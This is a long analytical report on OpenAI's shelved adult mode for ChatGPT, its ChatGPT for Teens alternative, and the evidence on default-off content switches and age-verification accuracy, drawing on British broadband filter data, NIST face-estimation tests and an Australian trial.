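The two warnings call for different remedies. A better age check would let in fewer minors, and the Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, so there was much to improve. But even a perfect age check would do nothing about dependence among lonely adults, so if the council was right about that risk, limiting the mode to adults would not have made it safe.

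The council had weaker evidence for that second warning than the phrase "suicide coach" implies. The deaths it had in mind happened while ChatGPT still largely refused to write erotica, so they are evidence that people can become dangerously attached to the chatbot without it, but they don't show whether erotica makes attachment more common or more harmful. The worry is plausible, and OpenAI had no good evidence against it.

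Some OpenAI employees questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted the company's stated mission of making AI benefit humanity, according to a Financial Times report cited in AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, had raised concerns about the plan and lost her job soon afterwards. TechRadar reports that OpenAI says it dismissed her after an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false", and not because of her objections. The timing alone isn't enough to tell which account is right.

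Engineers also found it harder than expected to make the models reliably write sexual content, which OpenAI had trained them to avoid. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web. A warning screen would have done little to prepare users if the engineers couldn't predict what the models would write.

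Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a plan with a "relatively small upside". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. The Next Web speculates that the investors' objection may have been decisive, but nobody quoted in these reports says which factor was.

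The investors would weigh the risks and benefits differently at xAI if its former employees were roughly right that sexual material made up more than half of Grok's traffic. OpenAI was selling a general assistant to the public and to companies, so it had more to lose from being associated with sexual material and could do without the extra users.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's explanation changed during March. At the start of the month, it said it was delaying the mode to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". Two weeks later, it told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time". When it shelved the plan, it told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on how explicit chats and attachment to a chatbot affect people.

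These statements can all be true. OpenAI was cutting side projects at the time and closed Sora, its video app, in the same week. If the obstacle was a shortage of engineers, the mode could return once they finished other work. If OpenAI really is waiting for research on attachment, the mode could take years, and the findings might count against it. By giving that last reason, OpenAI comes close to conceding the council's point about dependence. It knew no more about the long-term effects in October, when Altman gave a date, than in March.

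Newspapers reported the objections from staff and investors, mostly citing unnamed sources. OpenAI did not say in any of these three statements that it had given in to those objections.

### What OpenAI released instead

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the restricted version described earlier. It is not a separate app. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 go into it automatically, as do suspected minors, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The restrictions cover explicit sexual and graphic content, self-harm, violence, eating disorders and dangerous activities. The teen version also has break reminders and a study mode that guides teenagers through homework instead of doing it for them.

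Some of the rules address the dependence the council had warned about. With teenagers, ChatGPT should refuse romantic or sexualised roleplay and avoid speaking romantically itself. It also shouldn't suggest that it is conscious or feels anything, or encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), these limits apply to every user OpenAI can identify as under 18.

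Under the old plan, users would have had to count as adults to get erotica. ChatGPT for Teens instead gives users who count as minors a more limited version of ChatGPT, while those who count as adults get only the ordinary one, which still restricts erotica. An adult placed in the teen version can verify her age to return to the ordinary one, an option that MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) also mentions.

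This changes the consequences of misjudging a user's age. If the system took a fourteen-year-old for an adult, the adult mode could have given him access to explicit sexual conversations. Now he gets the ordinary ChatGPT, which lacks the teen protections but is still supposed to refuse him erotica. An adult mistaken for a minor would have missed out on an optional extra under the old plan, but now she loses part of a product she was already using until she proves her age.

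Mistakes of the first kind seem easy to produce. Common Sense Media sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with signs that the user was a teenager, including statements that he or she was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but did not move the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. A week of test prompts may not show how OpenAI's system would treat a real teenager over several months, but a user who says he is 13 is about the easiest case for it to detect. If the adult mode had relied on the same predictions, accounts like these might have had access to it.

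Adults who want some of the teen protections for themselves have fewer options. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that with the launch OpenAI effectively admits it knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. This goes too far, since a limit that suits a fourteen-year-old may just annoy an adult, and adults can already turn on "Reduce sensitive content". But OpenAI presents the rule against the chatbot implying that it has feelings as one for under-18s, and an adult who worries about getting too attached to a chatbot might want that rule more than any filter on sex scenes.

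## How far does a default-off switch decide who is exposed?

A default-off switch probably keeps mature content away from most people who don't care much either way, including minors, but it does much less to stop people who want it. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI assistant, so the closest evidence comes from the adult-content filters that British broadband companies began offering new customers in 2013.

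### Why people leave a setting alone

Changing a setting takes effort, even if it's only a few taps. Many people never notice they have a choice, or click past it. Others take the preset as advice. A parent who finds a filter already on, for example, may assume the company knows what suits most families. Once people think of an option as something they already have, giving it up can feel like a loss.

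These reasons don't apply equally to everyone. The novelist from earlier thinks the chatbot is being prudish about her love scenes, so she won't take the "off" default as good advice and has a reason to look for the settings menu.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, from studies comparing opt-in and opt-out versions of choices such as organ donation, retirement saving and purchases. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets where people chose yes or no, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

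The effect varied widely around the average. Preselection had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. The researchers estimated the heterogeneity at 98%, which means chance differences between samples explain only about 2% of the spread. A company that changes a default therefore can't expect a 27-point effect.

Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. The researchers speculate that people may have weaker preferences about products than about the environment. If they're right, a default might affect choices about sexual content less than the choice of, say, a phone tariff, since many people already know whether they want sexual content.

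Defaults also had more effect when the design made the preset look like a recommendation or the status quo. The effort needed to change the setting made no clear difference, which is surprising, but few of the studies varied it much. The researchers contrast these studies with Chile, which at one point replaced the tick-box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised statement. So the result doesn't mean that a company can put a toggle four menus deep without affecting how many people use it.

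Inattention also seems to strengthen defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence on people who decided quickly, and little or no advantage when people took longer. A default-off mode should therefore be most likely to stay off when users are busy with something else, and least likely when a teenager has all evening to explore the settings.

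The meta-analysis leaves out comparisons with active choice, where users must pick on or off before continuing. Its search for studies ended in May 2017, before today's chatbots existed. The British filters provide some evidence on active choice, because one provider used both that method and a preselected answer.

### What happened with the British filters

In July 2013 the four largest British broadband companies, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, agreed with the government that by the end of the year they would offer new customers a filter blocking pornography and other unsuitable material on every device using the home connection. According to the government's *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*, the companies would preselect the filter, so a customer who just clicked "next" would get it, and only the adult account holder could change it.

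A filter that is on by default corresponds to a mature mode that is off by default, because in both cases a person who does nothing gets the restricted version.

The industry called its scheme "Active Choice Plus", a confusing name because an active choice has no preset answer. ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015) describes a question that customers couldn't skip, with "Yes" already ticked. But Sky and some politicians described the other companies as just asking customers whether they wanted a filter, so the published accounts disagree about what customers of companies such as BT saw.

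Ofcom, the communications regulator, collected the companies' figures. Together with Sky's own numbers, they give this picture:

| Provider and period | What the customer met | Share using the filter |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTalk, when it first offered the filter | Active choice | 20% |
| TalkTalk, 2014 report | Preselected "Yes" | 36% of new customers |
| Sky, 2014 report | Question, reportedly with "Yes" preselected | 8% of new customers |
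| BT, 2014 report | Question, reportedly with "Yes" preselected | 5% of new customers |
| Virgin Media, 2014 report | The same, but many customers never saw it | 4% of new customers |
| Sky, to June 2015 | Automatic activation for some existing customers | 30–40% of new and existing customers |
| TalkTalk, to June 2015 | Question, with a move to automatic activation reported | 14% of new and existing customers |
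| Virgin Media, to June 2015 | Question | 12% of new and existing customers |
| BT, to June 2015 | Question | 6% of new and existing customers |

The TalkTalk comparison comes from *Ofcom report shows consumers don’t want filters*, by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group that opposed the filters. The group emphasised that 64% of TalkTalk's new customers had turned them down, but take-up still rose by 16 points, nearly doubling, after TalkTalk ticked the box in advance. Other things may have changed in the meantime, including publicity about the filters, so the pre-ticked box may not have caused the whole increase.

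If BT's box really was ticked, about 95% of its new customers unticked it, so a preselected answer can have very little effect on a screen that everyone has to deal with. Sky's explanation was that customers ignored such questions or "automatically click no without considering the implications" (Sky, 2016). People trying to get their internet working may well decline any extra offer.

A year after Sky launched its filter in November 2013, only 3% of its existing customers had switched it on, according to The Independent's *Sky is switching on porn filters by default from 2016*. Sky then contacted existing customers who hadn't made a decision and turned the filter on if they didn't reply. After this automatic activation, the filter was running in over 70% of the homes affected. Sky later said about two thirds had kept it, and in July 2016 it began activating the filter for all new broadband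 customers.

This is the most useful of the comparisons because the company and the filter stayed the same, but the two percentages have different bases. The 3% covers all existing customers. ISPreview's *Nearly Three Quarters of UK Sky Broadband Users Censor Adult Websites* (2015), correcting the Daily Mail, points out that the 70% covers only customers "who had not previously made a choice". That excludes customers who had already declined the filter, who were the most likely to turn it off again.

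The same confusion occurred in Parliament. Baroness Benjamin, a member of the House of Lords, said that 61% of Sky's existing customers had the filter set to its age-13 level, 1% to PG and 8% to 18, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Debate* (2016). These figures add up to 70%, so she was probably describing only the homes where Sky had activated the filter. For Sky as a whole, Ofcom's 30–40% is the safer figure.

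Even that is far above BT's 6%. Ofcom told a Lords committee that "Default-on does drive take-up", but acknowledged that it had only a small set of data.

The companies differed in other ways as well:

- Virgin Media put the question to only about 35% of its new customers. Most of its installations involved an engineer, who often skipped the screen, as ITPro's *Just one in seven households use porn filters* reports. If the 4% is a share of all new customers, take-up among those who saw the question was about 11%.
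- TalkTalk had offered a filter since 2011, so its customers had had longer to hear about it. The Independent's *Porn blocks* reported in January 2015 that TalkTalk was also moving to automatic blocking, which means that Sky may not have been the only company doing this when Ofcom took its 2015 figures.
- New customers met the question while ordering. Existing customers got a message that could look like spam, and fewer of them took up the filter. That would help explain why TalkTalk's figure was 36% for new customers in one year and 14% for everyone in the next.

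These differences make it impossible to say how many percentage points the default accounted for. But they can't easily explain a jump from 3% to around two thirds within one company, even allowing for the different bases.

### Did people who kept the filter choose it?

Supporters of active choice argued that parents would be more engaged if they had to decide for themselves. Sky claimed that automatic activation produced more engagement, but its evidence was mainly that people left the filter on, which they would also do if they had never noticed it.

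In 2016, only 58% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 knew that such filters existed, and 31% said they used one. Sky invited the account holder to change the settings the first time someone tried to open a blocked site, so if nobody tried, the filter could run for years without anyone thinking about it.

Inertia doesn't explain every home without a filter. In Ofcom's 2015 survey, about half of the parents who didn't use filters said they preferred to talk to their children and supervise them in other ways. Four in ten said they trusted their child to be sensible, and two in ten said an adult was always present. These are reasons for deciding against a filter, although parents may have thought of them only when a researcher asked.

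Similarly, if a company turned on a mature mode by default and 80% of users kept it on, we couldn't conclude that 80% had agreed to it.

### How much the filters protected teenagers

Ofcom counted how many homes had filters, but its 2014 report did not assess whether the filters worked (SCL, *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures*, 2014).

In their 2018 article *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material*, Przybylski and Nash of the University of Oxford first used 2010 survey data on 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16 in Europe. About 23% of the children in homes without filters had seen sexual material online in the past year, compared with 16% in homes with filters.

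If filters caused that whole difference, about 15 households would have to use a filter to prevent one child from seeing such material. The figure was 17 households for nudity and 77 for violent sex. The researchers had decided that a filter would be practically useful if fewer than ten households needed it to protect one child, so even the favourable result fell short.

The filters' real benefit may have been even smaller, because the comparison did not adjust for age. Parents of 11-year-olds were about twice as likely to use filters as parents of 16-year-olds (29% against 15%), and 11-year-olds were much less likely to have seen sexual material (7.5% against 35%). Children in filtered homes would therefore have looked better protected even if the filters had done nothing.

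For a stricter test, Przybylski and Nash publicly registered their analysis plan, then surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents. Nearly half of the parents said they used filters from their broadband or mobile company. This time, by the study's counts, about 39% of the teenagers had seen sexual material in the past six months, whether or not their home had a filter. Those in filtered homes were more likely to have seen violent pornography (14% against 7%).

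Some parents may have turned on a filter because they had caught their child looking at violent pornography, so the study does not show that filters drive teenagers to it. Such reactions could also hide a real benefit, since the teenagers in filtered homes might have seen even more without a filter. The study also relied on what parents said, and a parent whose broadband company had activated a filter automatically might not know about it and say there was none.

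Przybylski and Nash call the filters "entirely ineffective", but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that, and they themselves ask for controlled trials. Earlier research was mixed. Two papers using data from 2005, before most children had smartphones, found tentative signs that filters helped. Przybylski and Nash's own study a year earlier found no reduction in a wider range of unpleasant online experiences. The evidence does show that some teenagers in homes with filters still see pornography.

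Few children admitted to getting round the filters. In the 2015 Ofcom survey, about one in ten 12- to 15-year-olds said they knew how to disable one, and 6% knew how to use a proxy or a VPN, which can hide the site a person is visiting. Only 1% said they had used either. A later Ofcom survey, reported by ISPreview, found that 5% had disabled a filter. Children may not admit to this, and they don't need technical skill to see a picture on a friend's phone.

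Restricting an assistant is easier in one respect than filtering broadband, because a company such as OpenAI can train its own model not to write adult material, while a broadband filter has to recognise it on other people's websites. But the restriction can still fail. In Common Sense Media's tests, described earlier, Grok gave explicit replies with Kids Mode on.

By default, Meta puts teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which limit sensitive content and who can contact them. In April 2025 it said that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the built-in restrictions. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the figure reflects that requirement as well as the default. It also can't include teenagers who told Instagram they were adults.

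Whether the protections work is disputed. In September 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academic researchers and campaign groups on *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that only eight worked fully and that 30 either didn't work or no longer existed. Meta rejected the findings and said the report misrepresented its tools. Both sides had a position to defend, but the 97% figure doesn't rebut the findings, because it measures how many teenagers kept the settings and not what they saw.

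### Who changes the setting

Some people turn off a restriction because they want what it blocks, and others because they are annoyed by its mistakes. A family might have turned off Sky's filter because it blocked a health website, and an adult might enable an assistant's mature mode because it keeps refusing to discuss a crime novel. So the share of homes that dropped Sky's automatic filter, about a third, can't serve as an estimate of how many people would opt in to sexual content.

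Users who look for a switch tend to want the content more than those who don't. A default-off mode is supposed to work this way for adults, leaving the content to those who care enough to ask for it. Unfortunately, minors who look for the switch also tend to want the content more. The default best protects children who weren't looking, while a fifteen-year-old who has heard about the mode from friends has a motive to find it.

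Only the adult account holder could turn off the British filters on family broadband. But an assistant's user usually holds the account, so without an age check a minor can change the setting as easily as an adult can.

No assistant maker appears to have published the share of its users who turn on a mature mode. OpenAI has no such figure because it never released its adult mode, but xAI could presumably count the accounts with NSFW enabled. A useful figure would include how many people saw the option as well as how many chose it, and would separate adults from minors as far as the company could tell them apart.

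### An example with 10 million users

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users, of whom one million are minors, and does not check anyone's age. A user is "exposed" here if mature mode is on for their account. All the percentages below are made up for illustration, not estimates from Grok, ChatGPT or the British filters.

| Design | Assumed share of adults with the mode on | Assumed share of minors with the mode on | Adults exposed | Minors exposed |
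|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-on | 80% | 90% | 7.2 million | 900,000 |
| Active choice | 30% | 40% | 2.7 million | 400,000 |
| Default-off | 10% | 20% | 900,000 | 200,000 |

The table assumes that minors are more interested in the mode than adults are. On that assumption, switching from default-on to default-off reduces the number of minors with the mode on by 700,000, which no warning screen is likely to match. But 200,000 minors still have it on, and their share of the mode's users rises from about 11% to 18%, because the adults who leave mostly didn't care about the mode, while the minors who stay wanted it.

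The result depends heavily on the gap between the default-on and default-off rates. The 70-point gap assumed in the table is a little larger than the change Sky saw. If the gap were 27 points, the meta-analysis's average, and the default-off rates stayed the same, a default-on mode would expose 37% of adults (3.33 million) and 47% of minors (470,000). Turning the mode off by default would then spare 270,000 minors instead of 700,000.

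The effect of the default also depends on how determined the minors are. If half of them found the switch and turned it on, 500,000 would be exposed under default-off, so the default would protect fewer than half of the 900,000 exposed under default-on.

Some people with the mode on may never see sexual content, for example because they use the assistant only for recipes. The default-on row therefore probably overstates how many people would see it, and the default-off row overstates it less, because most people who turn the mode on intend to use it.

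### Advertised switches and other people's content

A company can still promote a mode that is off by default. Sky invited people to change its filter just after they had tried to open a blocked site, when they had most reason to accept. An assistant could do the same by declining to write a sex scene and adding that the user can enable NSFW in the settings. The mode would still be off for anyone who did nothing, but many more people would learn about it. If the app asked every user at signup whether to turn the mode on, the design would be close to an active choice, and the middle row of the table would be a better guide than the bottom one.

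Counting accounts also leaves out people who never used the switch, such as family members who overhear a kitchen speaker or women whose photos Grok altered. A default-off setting on every account might have reduced the number of users making such photos, but each user who turned it on could still have altered photos of many people.

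## How well do age checks separate adults from minors?

In the example with 10 million users, 200,000 minors had the mature mode on because nobody checked their age. An age check is supposed to stop minors and let adults through, but it can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance treats a minor as an adult, and a false rejection treats an adult as a minor. A service can always reduce one kind by allowing more of the other. For example, rejecting everyone would keep out all the minors, but also all the adults.

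Most of the evidence on age checks comes from social media, archived photographs and trials with volunteers. The only error rate from an AI assistant is for OpenAI's age prediction, and it became public through press reports.

### Ages that users state themselves

Self-declaration never rejects an honest adult, but it does little to keep minors out. In 2022, a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult age on it, according to Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022). The trade news site Biometric Update reports that the share was 22% by August 2024. Part of the fall may be due to a 2023 change to Ofcom's questionnaire, made to allow for children who had since edited the age on their profile. Ofcom also designed the survey to give a minimum, so the true share may be higher. It has since cancelled the survey's fifth wave, saying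 in *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5* that changes online had made this method of estimating profile ages unfeasible.

Many of these children probably weren't looking for adult content. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 so that he can join a social network will be listed as 18 when he is 15. xAI may take a Grok user's date of birth from his X profile, and he may have made it up years earlier for an unrelated reason.

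The 22% figure also doesn't measure how many minors would get past an age question in front of a mature mode. Lying on that question gives them immediate access, so we should expect nearly every minor who wants the mode to pass. On Grok's birth-year screen, one user didn't have to enter a false year.

British services have started to use stricter age checks. Among children asked to prove their age, the share who faced a check that Ofcom considers highly effective rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026, according to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*.

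### Why a face check for 18 may use a threshold of 25

Companies that sell facial age estimation often advertise their mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated age and the real one. NIST, the American standards institute, runs the main public test of such software. Its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested developers' algorithms on about eleven million official photographs. In the August 2025 edition, mean errors for people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 years for the worst.

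Mean error is a poor guide to how an age gate will perform, as Hanaoka and colleagues point out. An algorithm that estimates every 17-year-old to be 14 has a mean error of three years but lets none of them in. One that gets nine out of ten 17-year-olds exactly right and estimates the tenth to be 27 has a mean error of only one year but lets in a tenth of them.

Since errors of two or three years are normal, a service that accepted anyone with an estimated age of 18 or older would let in many 16- and 17-year-olds. Services can therefore set a higher threshold, which NIST calls a challenge age. Under "Challenge-25", people the software estimates to be 25 or older get in, and everyone else has to prove their age some other way.

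The table gives the percentage of people who passed at thresholds of 25 and 28 for five of the 33 algorithms in that edition. Each figure is an average over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | Aged 14, threshold 25 | Aged 17, threshold 25 | Aged 18, threshold 25 | Aged 20, threshold 25 | Aged 17, threshold 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 002 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
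| Cognitec 000 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Yoti 003 | 1.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 1.9% |
| Dermalog 002 | 4.6% | 15.2% | 18.9% | 32.2% | 4.1% |
| Hzailu 001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% | 26.3% |

These percentages are false acceptances for the 14- and 17-year-olds but correct acceptances for the 18- and 20-year-olds if the age limit is 18. NIST counts the latter as errors too, because it also considers rules with a limit of 21. Idemia's algorithm is very good at keeping out 17-year-olds, but it also turns away 97% of 18-year-olds and about 90% of 20-year-olds. Like the others, it can barely distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A threshold of 25 works by picking out people who are well past 18, so nearly all of the youngest adults have to use another method.

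Raising Yoti's age threshold to 28 cuts the share of 17-year-olds it wrongly accepts from 6.7% to 1.9%. But the share of 20-year-olds who pass also falls, from 24.2% to 7.3%.

The choice of software matters at least as much as the threshold. With the threshold set at 25, the weakest algorithm in the table lets in more than half of 17-year-olds, so knowing that a service uses facial age estimation is no use without knowing which algorithm it uses.

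The technology is still improving. By 15 May 2026, a newer algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate under Challenge-25, at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Another new entry, from Onfido, wrongly rejected 6.0% of women, the lowest rate so far, and 12.8% of men, the second-lowest. Biometric Update does not give the ages of the people tested, so these rates can't be compared directly with the table.

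Patrick Grother, who leads this testing at NIST, has suggested that age estimation could be as effective as reading the date of birth on an ID, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. That is plausible for a 40-year-old but clearly not for a 19-year-old, because her face can't establish that she is an adult the way the date on her ID can.

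### Whose age the software gets wrong

Most of the algorithms let in more girls than boys. At an age threshold of 25, Yoti's passes 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys. A few do the reverse, including one from Neurotechnology that passes 24.8% of boys and 17.8% of girls.

The differences by origin can be even larger. Innovatrics 001 is among the better algorithms overall, but it passes about 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, against 1.4% of those born in East Asia and practically no boys born in Eastern Europe. These groups are small, and the 17% figure could be off by about four percentage points, but the gap is much larger than that.

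NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It doesn't try to read skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because the software may respond to other features, such as jaw shape. Its figures therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from skin colour.

An operator that sets one threshold for everybody therefore gives some groups of teenagers much less protection than others. The bias probably affects adults in the opposite way. If software tends to underestimate the age of men from some region, it will let in few teenage boys from that region but will also ask more of the adult men for proof of age, such as a passport.

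NIST's photographs also differ from selfies. The figures above come from pictures taken in an office against a plain background, with glasses removed. False acceptances rise with poorer photographs, such as the webcam pictures from border crossings, and a selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be closer to those. NIST does not test live sessions, in which a person can move into better light or try again. It also does not test attempts to fool the software.

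### What the Australian trial found

Australia tested age estimation systems on live volunteers, most of them school students. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports the results, covering more than 27,000 facial tests. The best systems had mean errors of 1.3 to 1.5 years, and most accepted at least 92% of adults at an 18+ gate that required an estimated age of at least 19.

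The detailed tables cover gates at 13 and 16, and show much worse results. At the 16+ gate, the systems accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds, 38% of 13-year-olds and a quarter of younger children. These figures are averages for six providers, after the testers excluded two others for consistently poor performance. The systems also wrongly rejected 13.9% of 16-year-olds according to the table, or 8.5% according to the accompanying text. The report does not reconcile the two figures.

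An age check at 18 won't produce exactly the same numbers, but there is no obvious reason to expect 17-year-olds to be much worse at getting past it than 15-year-olds were at getting past a check at 16.

The report proposes a buffer around the age limit. In its example, a service for adults accepts people who look 21 or older, rejects those who look under 15 and sends everyone in between to a second check. The report calls it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect age estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error. That is fair, but its claim that false acceptances approach zero once the estimated age reaches 21 or 22 looks too optimistic. In NIST's tests, even software that did well estimated that 2% to 7% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older.

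The trial's findings on skin tone are hard to reconcile. The age estimation part reports more false acceptances among users with darker skin and those aged 16 to 20, and less accurate results for female-presenting users near the age limits. Elsewhere, the final report states that it found no significant evidence of systematic differences in error rates between skin tone groups. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that The Guardian analysed the data and disagreed. The newspaper found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Teenagers from these groups were more likely to pass as over the limit, and adults were more likely to fail.

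The Australian Government announced that the trial had found age assurance effective in protecting young people from explicit content. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, had already resigned from the trial's advisory board over its preliminary report and press release. The tables support the vendors' claim that their software runs on ordinary phones and gives an answer in under a minute, but they don't support using it as the only check to keep out 17-year-olds.

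### Checking a document

A passport or other identity document shows whether its holder turned 18 yesterday or will turn 18 tomorrow, a distinction no face check can make. Document checks can still fail if the software misreads the date, or if the document is forged or belongs to someone else.

Borrowing is the hardest of these to rule out. A photo of an adult's driving licence doesn't prove that the adult submitted it, and a teenager in the same house may have access to the licence. This is why Persona, which runs ChatGPT's age checks, compares the ID photo with a live selfie. Ofcom also accepts credit cards as evidence that a user is an adult, but they have no photo to compare.

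However, the match does nothing when the owner is willing to help. No document check can stop a parent who passes it herself and then hands over the phone. In a May 2026 survey by Internet Matters, as summarised by StartupNiti, about a quarter of British parents admitted helping their child past an online age check or turning a blind eye. Some of them may have judged that their 15-year-old was ready for a social network but might feel differently about an erotic chatbot.

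NIST's evaluation covers only faces, so it has no error rate for documents to compare with those above. After the Australian trial, the trade press advised using documents where the stakes are high and estimation where they are lower, according to Biometric Update. That seems right for keeping minors out, though it leaves out adults who have no suitable document.

Persona accepts passports, driving licences, national ID cards, residency permits and, in some countries, other official cards. According to OpenAI, the document must be valid and show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photo. Combining selfie and document checks helps most adults, but it can leave out young adults without valid ID. A 50-year-old woman whose only passport has expired can't use it, but she will probably pass the selfie check. A 19-year-old who has never learned to drive or been abroad may look too young to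 pass the selfie check and have no accepted document.

### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, when it still planned to release its adult mode within weeks. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now predict your age* described the tool as the way OpenAI would decide who could see adult content.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists conversation topics, times of use, account age, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age as signals. OpenAI does not publish how much each signal counts or the confidence level at which the system acts.

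Signals like these are only loosely correlated with age. Someone who asks about algebra homework at four in the afternoon could be a 14-year-old or a teacher. Soon after the launch, adults complained that ChatGPT had put them in its teen mode, and some objected to giving up personal data to leave it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

OpenAI can move an account to the teen version even after months of use as an adult account. It shows no advertisements to suspected minors, so it has at least a small financial reason to avoid mistakenly flagging adults as minors.

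In January OpenAI said users could appeal by submitting a selfie to Persona, but Persona may now ask for an ID instead or as well, depending on the country. Adults the system has moved to the teen version can appeal at any time, but whether other users have the option depends on their account. For a while, a bug in the phone apps showed "Verify age" to people who weren't eligible to use it.

The selfie stage has all the weaknesses of facial estimation described above. In the Australian trial, Persona's clients set their own thresholds, and OpenAI does not give its threshold on its help page. Persona is also not among the developers in NIST's August 2025 results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a 16-year-old who appeals would be reclassified as an adult.

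### The 12% figure

The 12% error rate mentioned earlier comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder and Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* both repeat the number from that report, so they don't confirm it independently.

The 12% figure probably means that the system classified 12 out of every 100 minors as adults. This is a false acceptance rate, not the error rate for all users. The Decoder adds "at times", which suggests that the rate varied and that 12% may have been one of the worse results. Neither account describes how OpenAI established the users' true ages, which would have been difficult because the people it most needed to count were those who had lied.

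According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the age check, the only barrier, had wrongly passed 12 per cent of them as adults, 12 million minors could have accessed erotica. Many of them would never have asked for it.

The reports also omit the false rejection rate, which is the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors. A system that misses 12% of minors is fairly impressive if it flags 2% of adults, but close to useless if it flags 40%. Without that rate, readers can't tell which of these OpenAI had.

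Neither article quotes a response from OpenAI to the 12% figure. In January the company had promised to keep improving the system's accuracy, but it has not published its own error rate.

### An example with one million accounts

Suppose an assistant has one million accounts, and minors hold 10% of them. NDTV's *OpenAI Brings Age Prediction On ChatGPT To Reduce Exposure To Adult Content* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January 2026. If 100 million of them are under 18, about one in eight would be a minor, which is close to the 10% assumed here.

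The assistant uses a face check and must choose between two thresholds. The rates are assumptions, though the published tests give some idea of what is realistic:

- At an estimated age of 18, the check accepts 40% of minors and rejects 5% of adults. The first rate is roughly what the Australian results at the 16+ gate would suggest for teenagers of 13 to 17.
- At an estimated age of 25, it accepts 3% of minors and rejects 30% of adults. Yoti's algorithm averaged about 3% for ages 14 to 17 in NIST's test. The 30% assumes that a fifth of the adults are under 25 and that another tenth look it.

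At the lower threshold, 40,000 minors and 855,000 adults pass the age check, so minors hold 40,000 of the 895,000 accounts that pass, or 4.5%.

In the second half of the table, only people who want the mature mode attempt the check. They are 10% of the adults and 20% of the minors, as in the earlier example of a default-off switch.

| Who attempts the check | Threshold | Minors let in | Adults blocked | Minors' share of passed accounts |
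|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (900,000 adults, 100,000 minors) | 18 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 4.5% |
| Everyone | 25 | 3,000 | 270,000 | 0.5% |
| Those who want the mode (90,000 adults, 20,000 minors) | 18 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 8.6% |
| Those who want the mode | 25 | 600 | 27,000 | 0.9% |

If everyone has to take the check, raising the threshold keeps out another 37,000 minors and blocks another 225,000 adults, or about six adults for each minor. That is a heavy burden on adults, especially since many of those blocked had no interest in the mode. If only interested people take the check, the higher threshold blocks about three extra adults for each extra minor it stops. The ratio is lower because minors make up a larger share of the people being checked, while the software's accuracy is unchanged.

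For the same reason, minors' share of the accounts that pass nearly doubles at either threshold, even though far fewer minors get in. A company could truthfully report that its check lets in only 3% of minors even though minors make up nearly 1% of its mature mode's users.

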